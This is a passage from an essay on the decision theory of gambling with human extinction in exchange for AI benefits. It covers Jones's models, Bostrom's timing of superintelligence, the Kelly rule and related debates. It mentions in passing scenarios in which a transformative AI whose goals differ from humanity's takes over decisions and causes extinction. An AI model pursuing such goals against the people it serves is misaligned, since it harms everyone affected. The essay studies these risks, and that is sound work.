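Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a single gamble. Adopting the AI kills everyone with some probability, and otherwise growth rises from 2% to 10% a year. In a more extreme version, success makes consumption infinite at once, which he calls a singularity. People die at a rate of 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years, and the planner discounts the future by another 1% a year. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting.

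| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

For γ = 2, Jones's formula gives a total utility of 325 without AI, about 342 with 10% growth and 350 with infinite consumption. Even infinite consumption is worth only 8% more than the outcome without AI, so the planner needs a chance of success of at least 325/350, or 92.9%, and refuses any extinction risk above 7.1%.

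Infinite wealth adds so little when γ is 2 or 3 because the average American already has close to the maximum possible utility. With γ = 2, the maximum is 7 and average utility today is 6, or 86% of it. With γ = 3, the maximum is 6.5, and today's average is 92% of it. With γ = 1.01, the maximum is 106, and today's average is less than 6% of it. A planner with this γ would accept a 93% risk of extinction in exchange for infinite wealth.

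Logarithmic utility is concave but has no ceiling, and for any γ of 1 or less the planner should accept every risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values of γ above 1. Even strongly concave utility therefore does not rule out enormous gambles. Jones's planner is cautious because utility has a low ceiling, which results from combining a γ of 2 or 3 with a year of life worth six years of consumption. Nobody has observed how much people enjoy consuming a thousand times as much as they do now, so the ceiling is an extrapolation from ordinary incomes.

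### Longer lives do not run into the ceiling

In the last two columns of the table, a successful AI is also assumed to halve mortality, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The acceptable risk then rises to between 25% and 30% for γ of 2 or 3. Most of the increase comes from the lower death rate rather than from greater wealth. With γ = 2 and growth at its ordinary 2%, the lower death rate alone would justify a risk of about 26%.

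Jones explains that mortality and extinction are "in the same units". Extra consumption adds less and less utility as people get richer, but each extra year of life adds a full year of utility, however many years a person has already had. To someone thinking only of their own survival, a chance of dying from AI is like a chance of dying from cancer, so a cure for cancer can offset some risk from AI.

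Value in the second model is therefore bounded in yearly consumption but, ignoring discounting, linear in years of life. A person who cares little for more wealth may still accept a large risk to live longer. The result also depends on assuming, as a scenario, that AI halves mortality. Jones thinks that an AI able to produce 10% growth would surely reduce deaths as well, but he does not estimate by how much.

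### Paying to reduce the risk

Both models treat the danger as fixed. Jones points out that investment in safety might reduce it, and that it may be best to delay using the AI until the risk stops falling. His utility functions imply that, to remove a one-off 1% risk of extinction, people at today's level of consumption should be willing to give up 5.8% of it every year for ever if γ is 1, 5.7% if it is 2 and 5.5% if it is 3. That is more than $2,000 a year for each American. People who disagree sharply about the gamble would give up nearly the same amount for safety, because small losses depend on the value of a year of life today and hardly at all on how much utility very high consumption would add.

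In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) focus mainly on safety spending. They model transformative AI, machines that can do every economically valuable task better than people, which they expect to take over the main decisions in the economy. In their best scenario, the AI shares humanity's goals and production grows about as fast as computing power, historically 20–30% a year. In the bad scenarios, its goals differ from ours and humanity dies out, at once or later, perhaps after the AI gains some new ability.

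Growiec and Prettner find that a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, even if the risk were already low. If some risk were unavoidable, the planner might prefer not to develop the technology at all. Only unbounded utility reverses this preference, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety. They conclude that the world spends far too little on safety. Their models leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, so the total danger may be larger than they assume.

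### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers a much larger medical gain than Jones does. He deliberately counts only the interests of people alive today, an approach that philosophers call person-affecting. Someone alive now can expect about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it now with a probability x of killing everyone raises average life expectancy if

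(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. The break-even chance of success is 40/1,400, or 2.9%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. His reason is that about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes. The 97% figure depends on 1,400 years of life being exactly 35 times as good as 40, an assumption he later relaxes. The table shows how the answer changes under his formulas when the only choice is to launch now or never.

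| Assumptions, added one at a time | Largest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years against 40, linear value | 97% |
| Discount future years by 3% a year | 44% |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 72% |
| Concave value with γ = 0.26 | 61% |

Discounting makes the largest difference. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth about 33 undiscounted years and an expected 40 years is worth about 18, so the prize is worth less than twice as much as the safe option, instead of 35 times as much.

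For the concave case, Bostrom applies the standard utility function to years of life instead of consumption. Health economists have found that people value longer lives roughly in proportion to the number of years raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85. He uses 0.74, which makes γ equal to 1 − 0.74, or 0.26, and gives a mild curve with no ceiling. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once. A person with his γ and 40 years left would refuse that coin too, but would accept a toss between death and 102 years, which many people would surely also refuse.

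As a check, Bostrom also tries a function with a ceiling, and the recommended delays become slightly shorter. The ceiling makes little difference because he sets it so high that the full gain from a much longer and better life reaches only 23% of it. A lower ceiling would matter much more. If value were 1 − e^(−x/40), so that 40 more years gave 63% of the maximum, the 97% threshold would fall to 37%.

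Bostrom discusses a view of this kind, on which dying at 40 is a misfortune but living to 140 is hardly better than living to 70. He suspects that people believe this because they associate age with illness and loneliness, which his scenario would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is evidence that people still value more life at 80, but not of how much they would value their thousandth year.

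### How long to wait

In reality, people could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom supposes that safety work removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year. In his simplest model, a year's delay exposes people to a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, and they should wait only while the fall in risk outweighs that chance. The next table is for a case in which safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, people discount the future by 3% a year, and life after a successful launch is twice as good.

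| Risk if launched now | Best delay, linear value | Best delay, γ = 0.26 | Risk at launch, γ = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 5.0% |
| 20% | none | 1.1 years | 17.9% |
| 50% | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |
| 80% | 11.1 years | 12.5 years | 21.4% |
| 95% | 12.8 years | 14.1 years | 21.6% |

Concave value lengthens the wait by a year or two and lowers the risk at which people should stop waiting from about 25% to about 21%. The pace of safety research matters far more than concavity. If research removes half the remaining risk each year and the initial risk is 50%, people with γ = 0.26 should wait 3.6 years and launch at a risk of 4.2%.

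Slower progress on safety can also shorten the best delay. With the same initial risk of 50%, the best delay is 8.4 years if safety improves by 10% a year, 4.4 years if it improves by 1%, and zero if it never improves, because waiting then gains nothing and people die in the meantime. The zero delay follows from the 61% threshold in the earlier table, so anyone who finds it absurd to launch immediately at even odds of extinction has to reject one of the assumptions behind that threshold.

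Safety research may go fastest once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then test it directly. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AI that matches human abilities is five years away, and safety improves by 5% a year until then. Once the system arrives, the rate jumps to 70% a year for a few months and 25% for the following year, then slows down. In this scenario, the best pause before releasing the system widely is 1.3 years if the risk today is 50%, and about nine months if it is 20%. If people can also choose how soon the system arrives, it is often best to build it quickly so that the period of fast safety progress starts earlier.

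The urgency comes from the daily death toll, so a cure for ageing that did not depend on superintelligence would make superintelligence less urgent. In another scenario, the best pause is about 34 years when ordinary medicine has already cut mortality to that of healthy 20-year-olds, people discount the future by only 1.5% a year, and the risk starts at 80%.

Bostrom advises moving quickly towards the capability, then being ready to slow down before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says the models don't support any particular policy on their own, because nobody controls the timing and a badly designed pause could do harm. Such a pause might drive the work to less careful developers or into the military, require oppressive enforcement, or turn into a permanent ban.

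### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's model leaves out future generations, and this affects its answer more than any diminishing value does. Suppose that humanity would otherwise continue at its present size for a million years. Extinction would then destroy a million future years of life for every person now alive. If those years count linearly and AI would not improve them, the acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 0.14%. If AI would make all of them twice as good, the acceptable risk rises to about 50%. Even then, future people would lose little from a delay, which is why Bostrom much earlier advised putting safety before speed.

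One critic in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that, by the same reasoning, every past generation should have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Others defended the focus on living people by pointing to falling birth rates, to politics that is almost entirely about present voters, and to a survey in which people asked in the simplest way did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone alive is happy. That seems right, and giving even a small weight to a million years of descendants would change the result. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view is not his complete position, and that it is useful to analyse one part of a complicated ethics at a time.

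Jones does count future people, and his results show that including them need not favor caution. If AI only makes people richer, a planner who discounts the future less should accept less risk. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as discounting disappears. If AI also halves mortality, the same reduction in discounting raises the highest acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because later generations also live longer and the population becomes larger. In a simpler example, the number of births each year stays constant and AI doubles lifespans. This doubles the number of people alive at any time, so a planner who wants to maximize total welfare should accept up to a 50% risk.

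The argument about future generations depends on what AI would do for them, and on whether other methods could lengthen lives just as well. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, and anyone who agrees with them should accept less risk than the levels in his tables.

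### What people would agree to

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes a different objection to Bostrom's paper. He thinks the calculation counts how much good life people would get but ignores most of what they want. Many people want their children and later generations to live, for its own sake. Häggström expects that the average person, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of a thousand years, would find the question mad and even 1% too high. He offers no survey, but Bostrom's own remark about the coin toss makes the guess plausible.

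Bostrom discusses concern for other people, but only for those already alive. Grandparents might want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, and young people an earlier one for the sake of their parents, and he expects these preferences to roughly cancel out. No similar opposing preference offsets Häggström's concern for future generations.

Häggström also argues that nobody should take such a step without informed consent. He thinks requiring everyone's agreement may be too strict, since it would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. He complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks policymakers may take Bostrom's conclusion literally, while Bostrom can too easily dismiss it as an exercise in working out one moral view.

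A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made a similar complaint, that a social planner decides about the operation and the patient has no say. Bostrom answered that patients normally make the final choice and that an analysis of the risks can help them make it. He added that the real decision will probably come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so it is worth knowing which way to push it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not mean that people have consented, and his models leave out those who would simply refuse.

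### Invented numbers

Jones describes his yearly risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up". The choice between them matters, because a planner with logarithmic utility would use AI for 40 years at 1% but never at 2%. His second model avoids this problem by calculating the acceptable risk, leaving the reader to judge the actual risk. The acceptable risk still depends on other uncertain numbers, especially γ and the fall in mortality.

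Bostrom tests many values, from a 1% to a 99% initial risk and from no safety progress to a 99% reduction in risk each year. Very long delays appear in only a limited part of this range, which is a reason to trust the pattern more than any single figure. But all his main tables assume the same benefit, 1,400 years of life, and use curves that economists estimated from choices about ordinary lifespans. If the gain were 20 years, the first threshold would be 33% instead of 97%. Varying the speed of safety research doesn't test the 1,400-year assumption.

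### When the people who decide are not the people at risk

Each model has one planner with one attitude to risk, but in practice a few companies and governments will choose for everyone. Suppose that a decision-maker has logarithmic utility, the public has γ = 2, and the yearly risk in Jones's first model is 1%. The decision-maker will use the AI for 40 years, while the public wants to use it for 4.5. By the public's utility function, the longer plan is worse than never using the AI, and as bad as adding a 23% chance of extinction to the plan the public prefers. If the public's plan is followed instead, the loss by the decision-maker's utility function is equivalent to adding only an 8% chance of extinction to the 40-year plan. When people's attitudes to risk are unknown, this asymmetry is a reason to lean towards the cautious plan, as Pettigrew's climbing leader does.

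It is less clear that the people in charge are the bolder ones. Jones thinks wealth should make them more careful, since the poor have more to gain from growth. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept at most 0.8%. Bostrom likewise expects old, sick and poor people to want an earlier launch than healthy and comfortable people. Neither compares the attitudes of AI developers with those of the public.

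However, people who build AI may benefit in ways that nobody else does. Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as reasons some might want to hurry. Häggström suspects that glory and ambition drive Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, more than money does, and fears that papers like Bostrom's will encourage him. A developer with such motives could be as averse to risk as anyone else and still launch too early, because some of the benefits go only to the developer.

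Bostrom also describes the opposite danger, that the launch is postponed indefinitely. If the people in control are always healthy and middle-aged, each group may prefer to wait a few decades, and so may the next. Competition would probably prevent endless delay, but a single dominant government or an international body could keep postponing the launch while the old and the sick, who had most to gain from it, died.

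## Bankman-Fried's double-or-nothing bet and the Kelly rule

Anyone who accepts a gamble that risks extinction because its expected value is high has the same reason to accept the next one. The economist Tyler Cowen pressed this point in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), an episode of his podcast Conversations with Tyler. Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was then a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. He agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham, and he felt strongly that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare. In the terms used here, he valued total welfare linearly and wanted to maximise its expected amount.

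Cowen then asked whether Bankman-Fried would play a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried answered, "With one caveat." The two Earths would have to be in universes that do not interact, because otherwise humanity might have settled the other planet eventually and the copy would not double the value. He also asked how anyone could know that the game works as described, but put that aside to "take the pure hypothetical". When Cowen suggested that repeated play would leave nothing, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

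Both provisos concern the facts of the game, and neither changes the assumption that value is linear, so that two Earths are twice as good as one. On that assumption, the bet breaks even at a 50% chance of winning, so 51% is just enough. Someone who thinks value grows with the square root of the number of Earths would need a chance of about 71%.

### Ten rounds, and then more

Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. The chance that anything is left shrinks much faster.

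| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths if so | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 6 in 10^30 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 7.2 |

The expected number of Earths after ten rounds is 1.22, but the player has about a 1 in 840 chance of ending up with 1,024 and otherwise ends up with none. Extinction is an absorbing state, meaning that a process cannot leave it once it enters, so a single loss cancels all earlier wins and rules out later ones. On average, the game ends after about two rounds.

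If play never stops, the chance of reaching Bankman-Fried's enormously valuable existence is zero. Yet each extra round raises the expected value, so a person with linear value has no best place to stop, and if they always play the next round they are certain to lose everything. They could decide beforehand to stop after ten rounds, but if they survived all ten they would want an eleventh.

The same happens with less dramatic odds. A person with linear value accepts any round in which

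(1 − risk) × (1 + gain) > 1.

Accepting a 1% risk of extinction in return for a 2% improvement raises the expected value, since 0.99 × 1.02 is about 1.01. After 500 such rounds, the expected value is 131 times the starting value, but the chance that humanity still exists is 0.7%. A long series of risky technologies, each a little better than break-even, would follow the same pattern. Extinction is certain in the limit if the risk stays constant, but not if the risk falls fast enough. If it starts at 1% and halves every round, humanity has a 98% chance of surviving an endless series of rounds.

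Someone with a concave value function may also keep betting. Suppose the chance of winning each round is 75% instead of 51%, and let x be the number of Earths.

| Value function | Chance needed to play the first round | Behaviour at a 75% chance | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, x | 50% | never stops | 0 |
| Square root, √x | 71% | never stops | 0 |
| Logarithmic, log(1 + x) | 63% | stops at 8 Earths | 42% |
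| Bounded, 1 − e^(−x/2) | 62% | stops at 4 Earths | 56% |

The person with square-root value needs better odds than the other three to play the first round, but once the odds are good enough they keep playing for ever, because doubling always multiplies their value by 1.41, however many Earths they have. For the people in the last two rows, doubling multiplies value by less and less as the number of Earths grows, until the next round is no longer worth a one-in-four chance of extinction.

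Bankman-Fried's answer drew attention again after FTX collapsed. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, reported that Judge Lewis Kaplan, on the day he sentenced Bankman-Fried for fraud, called him a man who would stake "the continued existence of life on earth" on a coin toss. Kaplan also said that Bankman-Fried knew his trading firm was spending customers' money on risky investments, political contributions and property in the Bahamas. The money was not his to use, so the conduct was wrong on any value function, and an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about why he did it. But Bankman-Fried had a fair idea of how risk-neutral behaviour affects a group of people. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that people trying to help the world would be over-represented among the most successful "and maybe least successful".

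### The St Petersburg paradox

Cowen had asked whether he could "St. Petersburg paradox" Bankman-Fried into nonexistence. In the paradox, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in St Petersburg in 1738, a casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. It pays $2 if the first head comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The chance of the $2 prize is 1/2, of the $4 prize 1/4 and of the $8 prize 1/8, so each possible prize adds $1 to the expected payout. There are infinitely many possible prizes, so the expected payout is infinite. Someone who maximises expected money should therefore give everything they own to play once, although half of all games pay $2 and three-quarters pay $4 or less.

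Bernoulli concluded that people should maximise the expected value of the money to them, which grows more slowly than the money itself. To a person with no other wealth and logarithmic value, the game is worth $4. With the square-root function that his contemporary Gabriel Cramer had suggested, it is worth $5.83. But if the casino instead pays sums whose logarithms are 2, 4, 8 and so on, the expected value is infinite under either function. Only a person for whom the value of money has an upper limit would put a finite worth on every game of this kind.

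Unlike Cowen's game, the St Petersburg game always pays the player something. But in both, most of the expected value comes from long winning runs that almost never happen.

### The Kelly rule

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how to exploit a repeated favourable bet without going broke. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), he imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire before the bookmakers hear them. The teams are evenly matched, so the gambler can bet at even odds, but noise on the line makes some messages wrong. If each message is right with a probability p above one half, staking everything on every game gives the highest expected wealth. Kelly remarked that this "would be little comfort", because a gambler who kept doing so would go broke with probability one.

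Suppose instead that the gambler stakes a fixed fraction f of current wealth each time. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. After N bets with W wins and L losses, a starting wealth V₀ has become

V = V₀ × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by N gives the average growth rate per bet. By the law of large numbers, the share of wins W/N settles towards p, so the growth rate settles towards

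G(f) = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

The rate is highest where its slope is zero, at p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f). Solving for f gives f = 2p − 1, the Kelly rule for even odds. At p = 0.51, the gambler should stake 2% of their wealth each round. Their wealth then grows by about 0.02% a round and doubles in roughly 3,500 rounds.

| Share of wealth staked | Growth of expected wealth per round | Long-run growth rate per round |
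|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.015% |
| 2% (Kelly) | 0.04% | 0.020% |
| 4% | 0.08% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.2% | −0.3% |
| 50% | 1% | −12% |
| 100% | 2% | certain ruin |

Larger stakes always raise expected wealth, but staking more than 2% of wealth per round reduces long-run growth, and staking more than about 4% makes it negative. After 1,000 rounds at 10%, the average wealth of a large crowd of gamblers would be about seven times their starting wealth. The typical gambler, with 510 wins and 490 losses, would have lost 95%.

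G(f) is also the expected change in the logarithm of wealth from one bet. Someone who values money logarithmically and maximises expected value therefore makes the Kelly bet, even if they can bet only once. Such a person never stakes everything unless sure of winning, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Kelly himself used the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets, and said that his reason had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. He wrote that a gambler whose wife allowed him to bet one dollar a week, without reinvesting his winnings, should bet it on whatever had the highest expected return.

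An investor who avoids ruin can still lose heavily. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) describes a simulation in which an investor with $1,000 makes 700 bets, each returning $1.14 on average for every dollar staked. Over 1,000 runs, the Kelly investor finished with a median of $17,269 and had more than $100,000 in 166 runs, but finished with $18 in the worst. An investor who staked half the Kelly amount had a median of $8,043 and a worst result of $145, and reached $100,000 only once.

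The Kelly rule's long-run advantage can also take many rounds to appear. A Kelly bettor with a 51% chance of winning each round has only about a 62% probability of being ahead after 1,000 rounds, and about 84% after 10,000. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* offers theory and evidence that the wait is longest in risky situations such as new business ventures.

### Samuelson's objection

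Paul Samuelson argued for decades that long-run growth is not a reason for everyone to follow the Kelly rule. In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), he complained that authorities were repeatedly tempted to believe that maximising the expected logarithm of wealth at each stage also maximises, at least approximately, the expected utility of final wealth.

The teaching notes of Fight Finance reproduce an example from that paper, a bet that returns $2.70 or $0.30 for each dollar with equal chance. The average return is $1.50. Someone who stakes everything for 20 rounds has an expected $3,325 for each starting dollar, but would have 12 cents after ten wins and ten losses. Staking the Kelly share, 42% of wealth, each round gives an expected $45, and about $6.70 after ten wins and ten losses. A person who values the last dollar as much as the first should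 prefer the $3,325. The Kelly bettor will very probably finish richer, but that gives this person no reason to switch, because the $3,325 already accounts for how unlikely they are to succeed.

Samuelson accepted the mathematics of the Kelly rule. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), he granted that over many plays the Kelly bettor will almost surely beat "me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk". Ziemba accepts that the rule maximises expected utility only for people with logarithmic utility, but defends it as a practical method for people who want their capital to grow.

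In an earlier paper, *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson describes offering colleagues at lunch a coin toss in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets. Samuelson proved that nobody who maximises expected utility should accept the 100 bets if they would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they might reach along the way, even though the chance of losing money over 100 tosses is tiny. After 99 tosses, such a person would refuse the last. Knowing that, they are in effect deciding whether to accept 99 tosses, and would refuse the 99th, and so on back to the first.

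The proof assumes that the person would reject the bet at every level of wealth. Samuelson warned that someone who would accept the bet once they were richer might reasonably accept a long sequence of them. Ross (1999) argued that such cases are fairly common, and that accepting a series of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory.

Samuelson also attacked the rule of choosing whichever option is more likely to leave you better off. Someone following it would accept a 51% chance of winning a million dollars against a 49% chance of losing a million, a bet few people could afford and fewer would want. The rule can also rank options in a circle. Suppose bet X has a 51% chance of a small gain and a 49% chance of a large loss, while bet Z has a 51% chance of a small loss and a 49% chance of a large gain. X is more likely than not to beat doing nothing, and doing nothing is more likely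 than not to beat Z, but Z beats X about 74% of the time. This example does not refute the case for Kelly, which relies on probabilities that approach 100%, but that case is still based on how often one comes out ahead, without regard to how much.

Samuelson thought his colleague had confused adding risks with subdividing them. A hundred bets of $200 against $100 put $10,000 at risk, while a hundred bets of $2 against $1 put only the original $100 at risk. Nearly anyone should accept the smaller bets, because every smooth value curve is almost straight over small enough amounts. A Kelly bettor also subdivides, by staking 2% at a time, but Cowen's game doesn't allow smaller stakes.

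### Averages over people and averages over time

The physicist Ole Peters has tried to give the Kelly rule a more fundamental basis using ergodicity, an idea from physics. A quantity is ergodic if its average over many copies of a system at one moment equals its average in a single system over a long time. Wealth that grows by multiplication is not ergodic. For example, if a coin toss raises your wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails, wealth averaged over many people grows by 5% a toss. But one person who keeps playing loses about 5% a toss over time, since a head and a tail together multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 tosses, average wealth is 131 times the starting amount, while a person who got 50 heads has about 0.5% of their starting wealth left.

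Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, argue that an expected value is meaningful only if a large group actually exists to average over, or if the quantity is ergodic. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, Peters shows that Bernoulli's expected logarithm equals the average growth rate over time when each gamble multiplies wealth. He considers this the true reason for using a logarithm, and objects that allowing any utility function lets economists justify reckless behaviour.

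The economists Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang have defended the standard theory against Peters, and their defence seems to succeed. The conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern placed on a person's choices require consistency among gambles but do not involve repetition or time. Someone can meet them all while caring only about the average of the possible outcomes. Peters gives people who want growth and will keep betting a good reason to maximise it. Samuelson's bettor wants something else, and so can agree with every calculation and still stake everything.

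*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) tested in Copenhagen whether people behave as Peters predicts. Eighteen people began each of two days in the laboratory with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155. They lay in a brain scanner and learned by watching how nine abstract images changed their wealth. On one day each image added or subtracted a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner, and on the other it multiplied their wealth by a factor between roughly a half and two. They then chose 312 times between pairs of gambles made from the images, and at the end of the day the computer applied ten of the chosen gambles, picked at random, to their real money. Nobody told them that the two days differed.

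Linear utility maximizes growth over time when gains add, and logarithmic utility does so when they multiply. The participants' choices shifted accordingly, from roughly linear on the additive day to roughly logarithmic on the multiplicative day. Meder and colleagues conclude that the shift fits the growth theory better than theories in which each person has one fixed utility function.

The experiment had only eighteen participants, most in their twenties. The average possible change per decision was also larger on the multiplicative day, 413 kroner against 268, and the larger stakes alone might have made people more careful. The experiment studied how people choose, so it cannot settle whether someone with linear value is making a mistake.

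### Why a civilisation cannot bet like Kelly

Kelly wrote that his theory requires a gambler who can reinvest profits and vary the size of the bet. Humanity can do neither when it bets its own survival. It cannot stake 2% of its existence on a dangerous technology, and after a loss nobody is left to bet again. If people lived in many self-sufficient settlements, they could perhaps let one settlement in fifty try the technology first. That would help only if the danger stayed within that settlement, and a hostile AI might spread to the others.

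There is also only one world to average over. If a million separate Earths each played ten rounds of Cowen's game, about 1,190 would survive with 1,024 Earths apiece. The total would be 1.22 million Earths, which matches the expected value. Someone who believes that many Earths exist, and cares about all of them equally, has a reason to treat the average as a real outcome. If there is only one Earth, its inhabitants will never see that average.

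The odds would also be guesses. A Kelly bettor who believes the chance of winning is 51% when it is really 49% loses about 0.06% of wealth a round, slowly enough to notice the mistake. This sensitivity to error is one reason many investors stake less than the full Kelly amount. Humanity could not learn the odds from past rounds, because it would survive to observe only wins. Uncertainty about the odds also does not make a person with linear value more careful. Suppose the chance of winning is the same in every round and is equally likely to be 41% or 61%, which averages 51%. The expected value of ten rounds rises from 1.22 to 3.7 Earths, almost all of it from the 61% case, while the chance of survival is still under 0.4%.

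*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a LessWrong forum post by the pseudonymous harsimony (2024), builds the Kelly rule into the value function of Jones's model of AI and extinction. harsimony points out that if value is linear in population, and AI speeds up population growth, a society that makes the choice repeatedly is bound to ruin itself. Replacing population with its logarithm cuts the acceptable risk only from 52% to 36%, though a more sharply curved function cuts it to 8%.

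A Kelly bettor would still refuse a 36% risk, as they would any chance of losing everything. Kelly bettors give ruin a value of minus infinity, whereas Jones and harsimony give extinction a value of zero, which is why Jones's planner with logarithmic utility could accept a one-in-three chance of it. Giving extinction a value of minus infinity wouldn't solve the problem, because humanity could then never accept even a one-in-a-trillion risk of it for any benefit, and would have to give up everything else to make its survival slightly more likely.

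### Bundles of risks that can be survived

Caution can become unreasonable when a gamble is repeated and its losses are survivable. In *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, the philosopher Stefánsson considers a planner who is risk-averse in Buchak's sense, valuing wellbeing linearly but weighting probabilities by r(p) = p². The planner is offered an even chance of gaining two units of wellbeing or losing one. This gamble has a risk-weighted value of −1 + 3 × (1/2)² = −0.25, so the planner refuses it. A package of three independent gambles of this kind has a value of about +0.09, so the planner should accept it. A planner who weighs losses three times as heavily as equal gains refuses one such gamble, is indifferent to two and accepts three.

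This looks like the lunch colleague's reply, but Samuelson's theorem doesn't apply because neither planner maximises expected utility over final outcomes in the standard way. Commitment is still a problem, since a planner who knows they would refuse the last gamble may reason backwards and refuse them all. Stefánsson suggests that governments can avoid this with laws that bind them in advance, like those that stop them from interfering with interest rates.

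He also argues that a single gamble looks less frightening when considered alongside the other risks society already faces. If the future is already uncertain but promising, the same risk-averse planner accepts the gamble on its own. So people who take a long view should often be bolder about social experiments than those who judge each one separately.

The argument requires the gambles to be largely independent. If all three succeed or fail together, their value as a package falls to −0.75. The argument also requires that people can stop a failed experiment. Stefánsson's example of the difficulty is Sweden's decision in the 1990s to fund privately run schools. Most experts now think the policy harmed education, but it created companies with money to lobby against reversing it.

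Above all, the argument requires that no gamble risk extinction, and it reverses if one does. Suppose a planner whose value is linear in wellbeing can take a gamble with equal chances of two units of wellbeing and extinction, and afterwards expects to face ordinary gambles worth half a unit each. If the planner expects two of these later gambles, the risky option is worth 0.5 × (2 + 1) = 1.5 and refusing is worth 1, so the planner takes the risk. If the planner expects a hundred, the risky option is worth 0.5 × (2 + 50) = 26 and refusing is worth 50, so the planner refuses. People therefore lose more by risking extinction when they expect a longer good future.

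Bankman-Fried's bet is an exception to this reasoning only because its prize doubles the value of the whole future instead of adding a fixed amount to it. Most real risks don't offer such a prize. A technology that makes the next century twice as good adds little to the value of a million-year future, so a person with linear value should refuse to run even a small risk of extinction for it.

### Tiny chances of vast value

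If the prize does scale with everything at stake, linear value leads to the fanaticism described earlier. On a linear view, playing a hundred rounds of Cowen's game is better than keeping the Earth for certain, although the chance of having anything left is about 6 in 10^30.

It is hard to avoid this result without accepting another problem. Suppose someone offers to make humanity's future a thousand times as good in return for reducing the chance of having a future by one part in a hundred. The offer sounds excellent, but if people accept it 1,000 times, the chance of any future at all falls to 0.004%. Anyone who would rather have what they started with must either turn down the offer at some point or deny that a series of improvements is an improvement overall. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have argued that every theory of risk must be reckless about tiny chances, be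 timid about small risks, or give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Bounded value leads to timidity. With the earlier function 1 − e^(−500x), a person sure of 1% of all reachable resources would pass up a hundredfold gain to avoid a 1% risk of losing everything. This may seem reasonable if the sure 1% is already a wonderful place to live, and excessive if you think of the people who could have lived on the other 99%. I see no way to choose between timidity and recklessness by decision theory alone.

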